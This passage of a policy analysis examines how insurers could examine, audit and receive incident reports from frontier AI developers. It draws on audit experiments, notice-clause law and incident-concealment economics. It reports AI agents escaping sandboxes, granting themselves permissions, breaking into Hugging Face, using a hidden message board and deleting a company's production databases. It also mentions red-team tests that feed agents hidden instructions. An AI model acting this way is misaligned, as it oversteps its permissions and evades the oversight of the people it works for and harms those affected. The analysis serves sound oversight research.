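These terms would push the insurer to examine the developer earlier, because the insurer could no longer rely on avoiding payment. But if only the knowledge of named executives counts, everyone else has a reason to keep bad news from them, so the list of names would have to include the people who run the safety tests.

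Rescission also harms victims, who had no part in the application. Many American states limit an insurer's right to rescind compulsory car insurance once a driver has injured someone. A law requiring catastrophic cover could similarly make the insurer pay the victims, then let it recover the money from a developer that lied. The developer would still face a penalty, but the insurer might recover little from a judgment-proof developer, so it would have a strong reason to check a developer before covering it.

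### What AI insurers test

Several companies examine AI systems before insuring them. Munich Re first checks how the customer built the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses the model's past performance to estimate how often the model will underperform, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The method suits a fraud detection model because it makes thousands of decisions a day and people can later count its mistakes.

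Armilla, a Canadian firm that sells cover on behalf of Lloyd's underwriters, tests models too. Its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, said the firm can "project out the probability of that model failing" without years of claims data, according to Reuters' *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (2025). Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million per customer and $5 million per model, a small fraction of what a catastrophe would cost.

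The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and arranges insurance for them. The standard has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC first helps the customer fix gaps and then attacks the agent, for example by giving it hidden instructions or trying to extract private data. An outside auditor reviews the evidence. AIUC then issues the certificate and repeats the technical tests every quarter.

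| Seller | What it examines | Typical cover | Who pays claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Development process, data and past performance | Errors by a model with a measurable task | Munich Re |
| Armilla | Tests of the customer's model | Liability of businesses that sell or use AI | Lloyd's underwriters |
| AIUC | Controls and behaviour of a named agent | Harm caused by a certified agent | Beazley, for its first products |

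The last column matters because the usual argument for having insurers examine developers is that insurers lose money when they are wrong. Armilla and AIUC, however, are agents that write policies for other insurers. A bad test would hurt their reputation and perhaps their commission, but most of the loss would fall on the insurer behind them, so that insurer has to judge whether the agent is testing properly.

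Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, makes a related criticism in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. The customer chooses which agent to certify and which AIUC-accredited auditor to use. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt the company directly. The strength of that reply depends on AIUC's share of the losses.

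AIUC discloses its interest. In July 2026, it sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. The company warned that relying on a few testers could create "correlated false confidence", and said that testing the underlying model cannot establish that an agent built on it is properly controlled.

A certificate for a customer service agent likewise reveals little about the company that trained the model. An examiner of a frontier developer would have to include models that staff use before release or that never go on sale. Such a model might write code for its successor, have access to the company's computing clusters and run with fewer safeguards than the public version. The examiner would also need to know who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and who can overrule the safety team before a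 launch. AIUC-1 certifies particular agents, and Munich Re estimates errors on a defined task, so neither method was designed to answer these questions.

The market helps explain the gap. Trout and colleagues point out that smaller AI companies buy insurance because it helps them win business customers. Those customers want assurance about the product they are buying and have little reason to pay for an inspection of the developer's unreleased models.

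### Visits, conditions and changes of model

A site visit lets an insurer test the claims a developer makes on a form. An inspector could watch staff shut down a misbehaving agent, compare the list of people who opened the model weights with the list of those allowed to, and interview the engineers who ran the last safety tests. Nuclear insurers' engineers have long done comparable work at power plants. Neither Munich Re nor AIUC describes such visits to frontier developers.

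An inspector also has to decide which records to trust. AIUC advises against relying on a model's written reasoning, which may not match how the model reached its answer. It prefers records of the agent's inputs, the tools it used, its permissions, the approvals people gave and what happened as a result. A developer can delete or alter these records, so an insurer would want a copy that the developer cannot change.

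The insurer can turn what it finds into conditions of cover. It might require a developer to store model weights on restricted machines, or refuse to cover harm from a containment fault that the developer doesn't fix within 30 days. Faults worth looking for include those described in AI Frontiers by Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours compulsory insurance. He says a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, revealed weakened safeguards and broken containment.

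A yearly policy also has to cope with models that change every few months. Weil suggests that policies cover the developer as a whole and that three kinds of change trigger a new examination:

- a new frontier training run
- a decision to publish a model's weights
- abilities beyond those the insurer evaluated

Ordinary updates would stay under the existing policy. AIUC's longer list for agents includes new tools or permissions, greater autonomy, changes to monitoring, and a serious near miss. AIUC recommends retesting only what the change could have affected, if the company can show that the rest is unchanged.

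New abilities are the hardest trigger to enforce, because the developer usually discovers them first and has fewer to report if it runs fewer tests. A training run is easier to verify because it uses a lot of computing power, which shows up in billing records. For internal models, the trigger would have to come before staff start using the model, well ahead of any launch.

Continuous monitoring would leave less to the developer's choice. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied a car insurance version of it in *Buying Data from Consumers*. A large American insurer offered new customers a possible discount if they let a device record their driving for a limited period. Jin and Vasserman compared the claims of drivers who accepted and drivers who did not, during monitoring and after it ended.

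Jin and Vasserman found the 30 percent improvement in safety mentioned earlier. But many drivers declined monitoring even though they could have expected to save money. Their model also predicts that if the insurer had to share the data with competitors, it would offer smaller rewards for monitoring and fewer drivers would sign up.

A developer could let an insurer see its test results and security logs as they come in, much as some drivers let car insurers monitor their driving. Car insurers know that hard braking predicts claims, but nobody yet knows which log entries predict an AI catastrophe. A developer could also move risky work to systems outside the monitoring, which is harder to do with a car.

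### Why checks become shallow

Cyber insurers have had more than two decades to improve how they examine applicants, yet many still rely on questionnaires. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that the answers often don't show how a company has set up a safeguard such as encryption. Joerg Proeve, the consultant and former cyber insurance executive, recalls in Insurance Thought Leadership that applicants reported having a second login step, but "half the time they didn't have it deployed properly". This is a recollection, not a measurement, but it fits the Travelers case.

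Cyber insurers began to verify applicants' answers only after the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021. An insurer of AI catastrophes might not be able to improve its application form after a first loss.

Brokers and customers prefer light checks, and an insurer that asks for a six-week examination can lose the business to one that asks for a ten-page questionnaire. Schwarcz and Wolff say this pressure has kept many cyber insurers using questionnaires even though they know of better methods. The two expect the same with AI, partly because few insurers employ people who could examine a frontier model. Such experts can usually earn more at the developers.

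Cyber insurers can scan a customer's systems from outside, but Proeve points out that this doesn't work well for AI. Testing a public chatbot may show how easily somebody can trick it, but not what data an internal agent can reach or what it may do without approval. To learn that, the insurer needs the customer's cooperation, and customers fear that the insurer will use their data against them in a dispute over a claim.

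The risk of being sued for careless safety work also holds insurers back. Kyle Logue, who helped make the original case for insurers as regulators, examined this risk in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (2015). Many American courts let even injured third parties sue over such work. In 1964 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against an insurer after a hoist carrying workers fell at a building site its engineers had inspected. The insurer would not have faced that claim if it had never inspected the site.

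Many states later protected workers' compensation insurers from such suits. Other insurers rely on the wording of their policies. Under a standard clause in American commercial policies, the insurer may inspect but does not have to, inspects only to set terms and premiums, and does not promise that the premises are safe. A court may or may not accept this clause as a defense when someone outside the contract sues.

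An insurer that inspects a frontier developer could face very large liability. It might write a policy with a $300 million limit, examine a model, miss a fault and then be sued for negligent inspection after a $20 billion accident. The policy limit would not apply, because the claim would be over the insurer's own conduct. Lawmakers could cap or remove this liability, but an insurer might inspect carelessly if it risked nothing by doing so. A law that required inspections and capped damages at some multiple of the policy limit would probably be a better compromise, since insurers could not then avoid liability by declining to inspect.

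### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Hiring an outside auditor helps with the shortage of expertise, but it matters who hires the auditor. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

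Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the factory's air and water pollution and reported to the regulator, but the factory chose the auditor and paid the bill. The experiment included 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 240 carried on as before. The other 233 got a new system with four changes:

- The experiment assigned each factory an auditor at random.
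- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also commissioned independent measurements under the old system to check the auditors' reports. The reports clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates, a common kind of air pollution, when 59 percent actually did.

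Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad firms with good ones. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

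The experiment introduced the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Randomly assigning auditors might not help much if they were still paid too little to do the work. AI auditors face the same conflict of interest, but their work is harder to check. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with an agreed limit, whereas a second team testing a model for dangerous abilities may use different methods and honestly reach a different answer.

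The Gujarat case also shows that a scheme can produce paperwork for years without anyone noticing how bad the information is. The regulator had received thousands of reports but learned how false they were only when somebody repeated the measurements.

### How often an audit has to happen

Suppose a developer can save $20 million a year by cutting corners on safety testing. If an audit catches it, the penalty is $100 million. An audit finds the fault half the time. If the developer considers only the money, it will follow the rules when

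a × d × F ≥ S

where a is the share of years with an audit, d is the chance that an audit finds the fault, F is the penalty and S is the saving. Here a × 0.5 × $100 million must be at least $20 million, so audits must take place in at least 40 percent of years. The developer must also be unable to predict which years those will be, or it will behave well in those and cut corners in the others.

The quality of audits can matter more than their frequency. If auditors find the fault half the time but report only half of what they find, then d, the chance that an audit finds and reports the fault, falls to 25 percent, and deterring the developer requires audits in 80 percent of years. If d falls below 20 percent, even an audit every year will not deter the developer.

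The penalty also has to be large enough. In the earlier pricing example, a developer that halved its risk saved $6 million a year in premiums. Losing that discount would not outweigh a $20 million saving from skimping on safety, even if an audit caught every fault. Rescission can also be too small a penalty. The $2 billion policy in the earlier negligence example is worth about $12 million a year to the developer in expected payments. If the developer ignored the greater risk of an accident, it would still come out $8 million ahead by skimping, even if it was sure to lose its cover after an accident. Refusing to sell it a policy that the law requires would be a much heavier penalty.

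*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports that the Gujarat regulator roughly doubled its inspections of a random group of factories. Inspectors found more violations, but penalties did not increase and average pollution hardly changed, because the regulator reserved serious penalties for the worst offenders and usually already knew who they were.

### Proposals for independent audits

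Governments could supply the audits that insurers struggle to arrange. The most detailed American plan is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes two checks that the act would create.

Large frontier developers would need an annual audit of whether they complied with the law and their own published safety frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also need a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This organisation would assess the developer at least every six months, according to PolicyRisk, and could see unredacted records at any time. The bill would also cover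 models that developers use only internally.

The bill would therefore fill much of the gap that AI insurers leave. But the developer would hire the verifier, as the factories in Gujarat did. The bill tries to protect verifiers' independence by letting the government revoke the licence of a verifier that loses it, and by asking the GAO to report on it every year. It does not assign verifiers at random or pay them from a common fund. The fine for a violation could be up to $1 million a day, so a violation would have to last at least 100 days for the fine to reach the $100 million in the example.

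OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. The action history in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and referral to committees. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

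The July version of the bill would have stopped states from imposing their own audit rules on frontier developers. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

That matters most for Illinois. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

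| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires annual independent audits from 2028 | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Requires annual audits, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | In committee |
| California SB 813 | Would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards | Failed |
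| Connecticut's 2026 AI law | Lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates help a company in court | Signed; pilot scheme |
| Virginia study | Asks a state commission to examine the idea | Ordered |

*An Act to amend the general business law*, a New York State Senate bill that has gone to a committee, would set rules for verifiers that large developers hire and would bar a developer's affiliates from the job. That bar would probably exclude a captive insurer, since the developer owns it.

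California's bill, like Senate Bill 3444 in Illinois, would have weakened insurers' interest in safety by blocking claims. Weil adds that a liability shield gives the developer a reason to take only the precautions that earn the certificate, even when another would prevent more harm.

He would instead have the insurer, which has money at stake, do the verifying or hire someone to do it. But he concedes that this fails for the most extreme disasters, which would bankrupt the insurer whatever it had found. For those, he would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Liability already discourages insurers from inspecting, and this would be a heavier form of it, so the rule would work only if developers had to buy cover and insurers had to examine them.

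An audit law would not automatically give the insurer the full audit report either. Under the federal bill, only a redacted version of the annual audit would be published. An insurer that wanted the full report would have to make access to it a condition of cover, and competing insurers would have to resist dropping that condition.

### Signs of a hollow audit

The scope is the easiest place to start. A report on "the agent" or "the model" that gives no version, tools or data sources may not apply to any system the company now runs. At a frontier developer, the scope should also list the internal models the auditor examined and give the date staff began using each one.

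Even when a certificate's scope is clear, the evidence behind it can be weak. Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of the AIUC-1 controls on safety and effects on society. He advises buyers to look at the underlying testing and ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. It also helps to know what problems the auditor found before the company fixed them. If the tester helped with the fixes before running the test, a pass shows that the fixes worked but gives little evidence of how the company performs without that help.

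An outsider who can't see the reports may still be able to judge the pattern of results. Suppose 30 percent of developers have a serious fault and an honest audit finds it half the time. Each audit then has a 15 percent chance of finding a fault, and 20 clean audits in a row would happen only about 4 percent of the time. A long run of clean reports could mean that the developers are unusually safe, but a second team should repeat some of the tests before anyone believes it. Results that cluster just inside a limit, as the pollution readings did in Gujarat, deserve the same suspicion.

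Business records can also help show whether audits are rigorous and whether insurers use them. If an insurer has never raised a premium, added a condition or refused a developer because of an audit, the audit probably serves to reassure someone other than the insurer. An auditor that loses clients after harsh reports and gains them after mild ones learns that its customers prefer mild reports. The regulator could ask each developer how many auditors it approached before choosing one, and why it left the last.

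## Getting incidents and near misses reported to the insurer

Between audits, an insurer learns about incidents mostly from the developer's reports. Every liability policy has a notice clause, which sets out what the policyholder must report and by when. Insurers developed these clauses for ordinary accidents and lawsuits, so a frontier developer could comply fully without reporting its most alarming incidents.

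### What a notice clause requires

The standard American general liability policy requires notice "as soon as practicable" of any accident that may lead to a claim. The policyholder has to describe how, when and where the accident happened, name any injured people and witnesses, and forward legal papers.

Claims-made policies are stricter about dates. The policyholder must normally report a claim in the policy year in which it arrives, or within a grace period of perhaps 30 to 90 days. Insurers call facts that could reasonably lead to a claim "circumstances". Reporting them early secures cover for a later claim. Some policies require this and others make it optional, but the policyholder must specify what happened, who might sue and why. American courts have often refused to count a vague warning as notice, so a developer could not rely on telling its insurer each year that its models might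 cause harm.

The effect of late notice depends on the type of policy. Under an occurrence policy, most American states make the insurer show that the delay harmed it, for example because witnesses had disappeared. Under a claims-made policy, most courts enforce the deadline even if the delay did no harm.

Harvard University lost up to $15 million of cover because it notified one of its insurers late. A group sued Harvard in November 2014 over its admissions policy. Harvard told its first insurer, which covered $25 million, but did not tell Zurich, which covered the next $15 million, until May 2017, more than a year after the deadline. Harvard argued that Zurich might well have known about such a famous lawsuit from the news. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that Zurich owed nothing, because the policy required written notice even if Zurich already knew about the lawsuit. A frontier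 developer that buys its cover in layers would have to notify the insurer of each layer.

A developer can also report an incident late because it does not know what its models have done. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, says that a week passed before OpenAI realised its models were responsible, and that it did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. In many policies, the time limit for reporting starts when the general counsel or risk manager learns of an incident. This protects the developer from losing cover over an incident that only an engineer knew about, but it also gives the developer a reason to keep the general counsel out of early discussions.

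On 29 September, a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Suppose a developer in this position had a claims-made policy that ended on 31 August. If it had reported the attack to its insurer in July or August, the September lawsuit would have fallen under that policy. Otherwise, the lawsuit would fall under the next year's policy, and the insurer that wrote that policy would have read about the attack and might have excluded it.

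Hiding a small claim can endanger cover for a large one. David Halbreich, the policyholders' lawyer, told Help Net Security that policies treat claims from the same or related errors as a single claim. If a developer settled a minor claim in 2026 without telling its insurer, and the same flaw caused a catastrophe in 2028, the 2028 insurer could argue that both claims fall under the 2026 policy. The deadline for reporting the 2026 claim would already have passed.

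Halbreich also warns about mergers. The company being bought usually gets an extended period for reporting claims over its past conduct, while a new policy covers conduct after the merger. A claim that involves conduct both before and after the merger can fall outside both policies. This could easily happen with a model that one company trains and its new owner releases, so the owner would be wise to notify both insurers.

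### Why a near miss may fall outside the clause

Suppose an AI agent escapes from its test environment and copies itself to a rented server, where an engineer finds it and deletes it within the hour. Nobody outside the company has lost anything, so nobody can sue. Most notice clauses would not require the developer to tell its insurer, because it has had no accident that may lead to a claim and would struggle to describe who might bring one.

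According to Bloomberg Law, Anthropic has told investors that models have been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions, granting themselves permissions they had not been given". An insurer covering up to $1 billion in losses would want to know which models did this, how often, and how far they got. Nautilus, citing Axios, reports that AI companies and security researchers are investigating thousands of problematic incidents. Most of these probably would not meet the usual test for notifying an insurer.

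The attack on Hugging Face may have had an earlier warning sign. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI researchers later revealed that the company's agents had been communicating on an internal message board since 12 May, and nobody erased it until early July. Even if staff had noticed the board in May, it would not obviously have counted as a circumstance likely to lead to a claim.

*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) points out that cyber policies usually assume an intruder, whereas the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production databases in April 2026 used valid credentials. The company's newest surviving copy was three months old. If a policy does not treat such an event as a security incident, the customer may have neither cover nor a duty to report it. Cyber insurers that explicitly cover AI often set a low sublimit.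 In the magazine's example, a company with $5 million of cyber cover might get only $500,000 for an AI claim, which gives it less reason to make one.

The insurer could instead list the events that a developer must report, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The list might include a model acting outside its permitted environment, or someone switching off the monitoring of a frontier model or copying model weights without permission. With a fixed deadline, such as 72 hours, the developer would not have to guess whether a court would consider a lawsuit likely. The insurer would have to keep the list short enough for its staff to read the reports.

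### What a report costs the developer

After a developer reports an incident or near miss, the insurer may raise the premium at renewal or exclude similar incidents from the next policy. If the report shows that the developer already knew about a fault when it last applied for cover, the insurer may also refuse a claim or try to rescind the policy.

The rules on circumstances soften the second of these, because an exclusion added next year would not affect a claim from an incident the developer has already reported. But they help only with incidents that are likely to lead to a claim. A developer that reports a near miss has no claim to protect, and if the same fault causes an accident two years later, the exclusion would still apply.

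Suppose a developer has a policy with a $1 billion limit, and the insurer puts the yearly chance of a full loss at 0.5 percent. If the developer then has a near miss and reports it, the insurer doubles its estimate to 1 percent and raises the premium by $10 million a year for three years. Half of the increase covers the higher expected loss, and the other half covers extra capital and the insurer's uncertainty about its estimate.

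Hiding the incident therefore saves $30 million. It also puts the developer's cover at risk. At 1 percent a year, the chance of a full loss over three years is about 3 percent. Suppose that after such a loss there is an even chance that the insurer discovers the concealment and that this voids the cover. The expected cost is

3% × 50% × $1 billion = $15 million

A developer that considers only the money will hide the incident.

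Now suppose there is also a 40 percent chance that an audit uncovers the incident during those three years, and that the penalty for hiding it is $50 million. This raises the expected cost of hiding it by $20 million, to $35 million, so the developer now does better by reporting.

Reporting is only slightly cheaper than hiding. If the audit's chance of success were below 30 percent, hiding would be cheaper. Hiding would also seem cheaper to managers who thought the insurer was overreacting and the risk was still 0.5 percent a year. They would value the threat to their cover at only $7.5 million and put the cost of hiding at $27.5 million. Overconfident managers are therefore less likely to report near misses, though theirs are the ones an insurer most needs to hear about.

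The calculation leaves out the possibility that the insurer could find out early and raise the premium anyway, in which case hiding would save less than $30 million. It also leaves out that a manager who expects to leave within a year may care about this year's budget and very little about a claim in year three, which would make hiding more attractive.

### Directors and the White House accord

David Sacks's suggestion about directors' and officers' insurance would add another drawback to receiving a report. It concerns the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. National Law Review's *Trump's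 AI Accord* explains that the accord has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories already had several of the practices in place.

Sacks proposed, in effect, that insurers could supply the missing penalty by denying executives their coverage. The Hindustan Times article only paraphrases his post and doesn't specify when he thought an insurer could do this.

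Existing policies suggest how this could work. A company applying for directors' cover often has to state that no executive knows of facts likely to lead to a claim. If a safety team warned the board committee of a problem in March and the company signed that statement in June without mentioning the warning, the insurer could contest claims arising from that problem. The insurer could also refuse a claim if the company missed a deadline for notifying it. Policies also exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but usually only after a court has made a final ruling on it.

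In each of these cases, the insurer would have grounds to refuse because somebody ignored the report or left it out of an application. A company that promptly passed the warning to its insurer and fixed the fault would normally keep its cover, though the insurer might add exclusions at renewal. Sacks's idea is sensible on this reading, but it also gives directors a reason to stay uninformed, especially since one director's knowledge often counts only against that director under these policies.

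American company law, by contrast, discourages directors from avoiding safety information. In 2015, contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2019, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, that shareholders could sue the company's directors for allegedly having no board-level system for monitoring food safety. Directors of a Delaware company such as Anthropic could therefore be sued for arranging not to hear about safety. Such lawsuits rarely succeed, but directors would still rather have a committee that receives safety reports than have to defend not having one.

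A committee does not guarantee that incidents will be reported. In *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety*, thezvi says OpenAI already had one at the time of the Hugging Face attack and argues that it either was not informed or failed to act. Sacks's threat would also have no effect on directors who have no AI cover to lose. Infosecurity Magazine says major insurers have sought approval for directors' policies that exclude every claim resulting from the use of AI.

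### Evidence from workplace injuries

In workers' compensation, experience rating ties an employer's premium to its past claims. An employer can therefore lower its premium by preventing injuries, by discouraging workers from reporting them, or by contesting their claims.

Deaths are the best measure of real improvements in safety, because employers can rarely hide them. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989) that without workers' compensation, the US rate of workplace deaths would have been at least a fifth higher. They studied the whole system of benefits and premiums, so the figure does not isolate the effect of experience rating.

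A systematic review by Emile Tompa, Scott Trevithick and Chris McLeod (2007) found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, and stronger evidence that actual citations and penalties do. But much of the research on experience rating measures injuries by counting claims, which would also fall if workers stopped reporting injuries.

Canadian studies suggest that employers respond to experience rating by contesting claims as well as by improving safety. *Determinants of Firm Workplace Health and Safety and Claims Management Practices* (Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon, 2002), a survey of Quebec firms, found that those with more at stake under experience rating put more effort into safety and also managed claims more aggressively. In Ontario, Douglas Hyatt and Boris Kralj (1995) found that experience-rated employers were more likely to appeal against decisions in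 workers' favour. Such appeals are lawful and sometimes justified, but they lower the employer's costs without making anybody safer.

Many injuries never become claims. Harry Shannon and Graham Lowe (2002) used a survey of 2,500 Canadian workers and found that 57 of the 143 who had an injury that entitled them to compensation, or 40 percent, had not claimed. Workers with less serious injuries were less likely to claim, and many may have thought it was not worth the trouble, so the figure does not measure how much employers pressured workers not to claim.

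Doctors and nurses have given more direct evidence of pressure to conceal injuries. In a survey the GAO published in 2009, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said employers or workers had pressed them to give insufficient treatment so that an injury would stay out of the records. Concealing an injury this way makes the harm worse. A developer could similarly skip a full investigation after a near miss because an investigation creates records.

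Tahira Probst, Ty Brubaker and Anthony Barsotti measured concealment at 38 contractors on a large American construction site, where a single insurance programme recorded injuries separately from the contractors' official logs. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (2008) reports that contractors whose workers judged the safety climate to be poor left 81 percent of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47 percent for those whose workers judged it to be good. The study covers one site and cannot prove that the climate caused the difference.

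AI near misses will probably be harder to uncover than workplace injuries. An injured worker knows about the injury and can gain from claiming. A near miss at an AI developer has no victim, and it may be known only to a few employees and recorded only in the model's logs.

### Drivers who pay for their own dents

A theory from car insurance explains which incidents people hide. Many insurers lower a driver's premium after each year without a claim and raise it after a claim. Actuaries call the resulting reluctance to claim "hunger for bonus". Jean Lemaire explains how to calculate it in *Bonus-Malus Systems in Automobile Insurance* (1995). The driver compares the insurance payment with all the extra premiums that would follow a claim, and pays for the damage without claiming if it costs less than those premiums.

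In France, for example, the rules cut the premium by 5 percent after a year without an at-fault claim and raise it by 25 percent after a claim. A driver paying €1,000 would pay €1,250 next year after one claim, or €950 without it. If the driver makes no further claims, that one claim adds €300 to the premium in the first year, €285 in the second and €271 in the third, or €856 in total. Ignoring interest, later years and any deductible, a driver who dents the car on a gatepost comes out ahead by claiming only if the repair costs more than €856, so the insurer won't hear about cheaper dents.

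By the same reasoning, a developer would hide every near miss, because the insurer pays nothing for one and reporting it would only raise the premium. The developer would be more likely to report an incident that had already led to a large claim, so the insurer would learn about many faults only after they had hurt someone.

Studies of real drivers have given mixed results. A claim makes the next claim more expensive, so a driver who responds to premiums should make fewer claims afterwards. Researchers have to separate this effect from the tendency of bad drivers to keep having accidents. Jaap Abbring, Pierre-André Chiappori and Jean Pinquet (2003) found no evidence of the effect in French data, but Abbring, Chiappori and Tibor Zavadil (2008) found evidence of it in Dutch data. The 2008 study also looked at the size of claims, because safer driving should prevent accidents of all sizes, while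 hiding accidents mainly removes small claims.

An insurer of frontier developers could watch for the same pattern. If a developer stopped reporting minor incidents after a premium increase but serious incidents continued, it would more likely be hiding the minor ones than preventing them. But with only five developers and a few reports from each, the insurer might have to wait years to see the pattern.

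### Estimating how many incidents nobody reported

An insurer can estimate how many incidents it has not been told about if an outside body keeps a separate list. Suppose the insurer has reports of 40 incidents at frontier developers in a year, and the outside body has a list of 25, compiled from regulators' files, customers' complaints and press reports. Ten incidents are on both lists.

The insurer's list contains 10 of the outside body's 25 incidents, or 40 percent. If that is also its share of all incidents, its 40 reports represent 40 percent of the total, which must be 100:

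40 × 25 / 10 = 100

Together the two lists contain 55 different incidents (40 + 25 − 10), so 45 are on neither. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count the marked ones in a second catch.

The insurer should treat 100 incidents as a rough figure because chance has a large effect on numbers this small. Even if every assumption holds, the 95 percent range is about 60 to 130.

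The largest assumption is that an incident's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. A serious incident that many people noticed is more likely to reach both. If there are really 100 incidents but this raises the overlap from 10 to 16, the estimate falls to about 63 and misses the other 37. Insurers most need the estimate when developers deliberately conceal incidents, but it is too low then as well, because a developer that hides an incident from its insurer will usually hide it from everyone else.

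The estimate can also be too high. If developers tended to report an incident either to the insurer or to a regulator, but seldom to both, the overlap might be only 5 and the estimate would double to 200. Poor matching would also inflate the estimate, for example if nobody realised that "unauthorised network access by a research agent" on one list and "a sandbox escape" on the other were the same event.

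Splitting the incidents by severity helps. Suppose the same lists look like this.

| | Insurer's list | Outside list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 20 | 15 | 9 | 33 |
| Minor incidents | 20 | 10 | 1 | 200 |
| Sum of the two estimates | | | | 233 |
| All incidents, without splitting them | 40 | 25 | 10 | 100 |

The insurer seems to hear about most serious incidents but very few minor ones, a difference that the single estimate did not show. However, the figure of 200 depends on just one incident appearing on both lists, and a second match would have halved it. A third list would help the insurer check whether incidents on one list were unusually likely to be on another. Even with more lists, the insurer could not detect a type of incident that never appears on any of them.

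*How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (2006), by Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues, applied this method to workplace injuries in Michigan. They matched the federal government's survey of employers with four other sources, including workers' compensation records, for 1999 to 2001. Comparing the sources showed that the federal figures missed 61 percent of cases. Including an estimate of the cases missing from every source raised this to as much as 68 percent.

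Most of the gap was therefore visible without any statistical estimate. The Michigan result is also less certain because the sources define injuries differently and measuring their overlap depends on matching records correctly. John Ruser of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the survey, discussed such problems in a 2008 review of this research. Les Boden and Al Ozonoff (2008) linked survey and compensation records in six other states and found that both sources missed injuries there too.

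For AI, the second list hardly exists yet, though public reporting laws may in time produce a usable one. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the public and to the European Union's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Model names, dates and a common set of categories would make the matching much easier.

### Comparing the remedies

An insurer could promise not to raise the premium when a developer reports an incident promptly, much as aviation's reporting system shields pilots from some penalties. It could also penalise concealment, or let the developer's staff contact it directly. The table applies these remedies to the earlier example, with the assumptions that a staff channel has a 25 percent chance of exposing a hidden incident, independently of any audit, and that the penalty is $50 million in either case. Audits still have a 40 percent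 chance of exposing a hidden incident.

| Remedy | Hiding saves | Hiding costs a solvent developer | Hiding costs a developer that the accident would bankrupt anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $15 million | Nothing |
| Audits and a penalty | $30 million | $35 million | $20 million |
| Staff channel and a penalty | $30 million | $27.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Audits, staff channel and a penalty | $30 million | $42.5 million | $27.5 million |
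| No premium increase for prompt reports | Nothing | $15 million | Nothing |
| No premium increase, plus audits and a penalty | Nothing | $35 million | $20 million |

The last column is different because a developer that a catastrophe would bankrupt loses nothing more if its cover turns out to be void, and its victims bear that loss instead. Such a developer would hide the incident even with audits and a staff channel, unless the insurer also waived the premium increase or the penalty was larger. With audits alone, the penalty would have to be at least $75 million, and the developer would have to pay it before any catastrophe.

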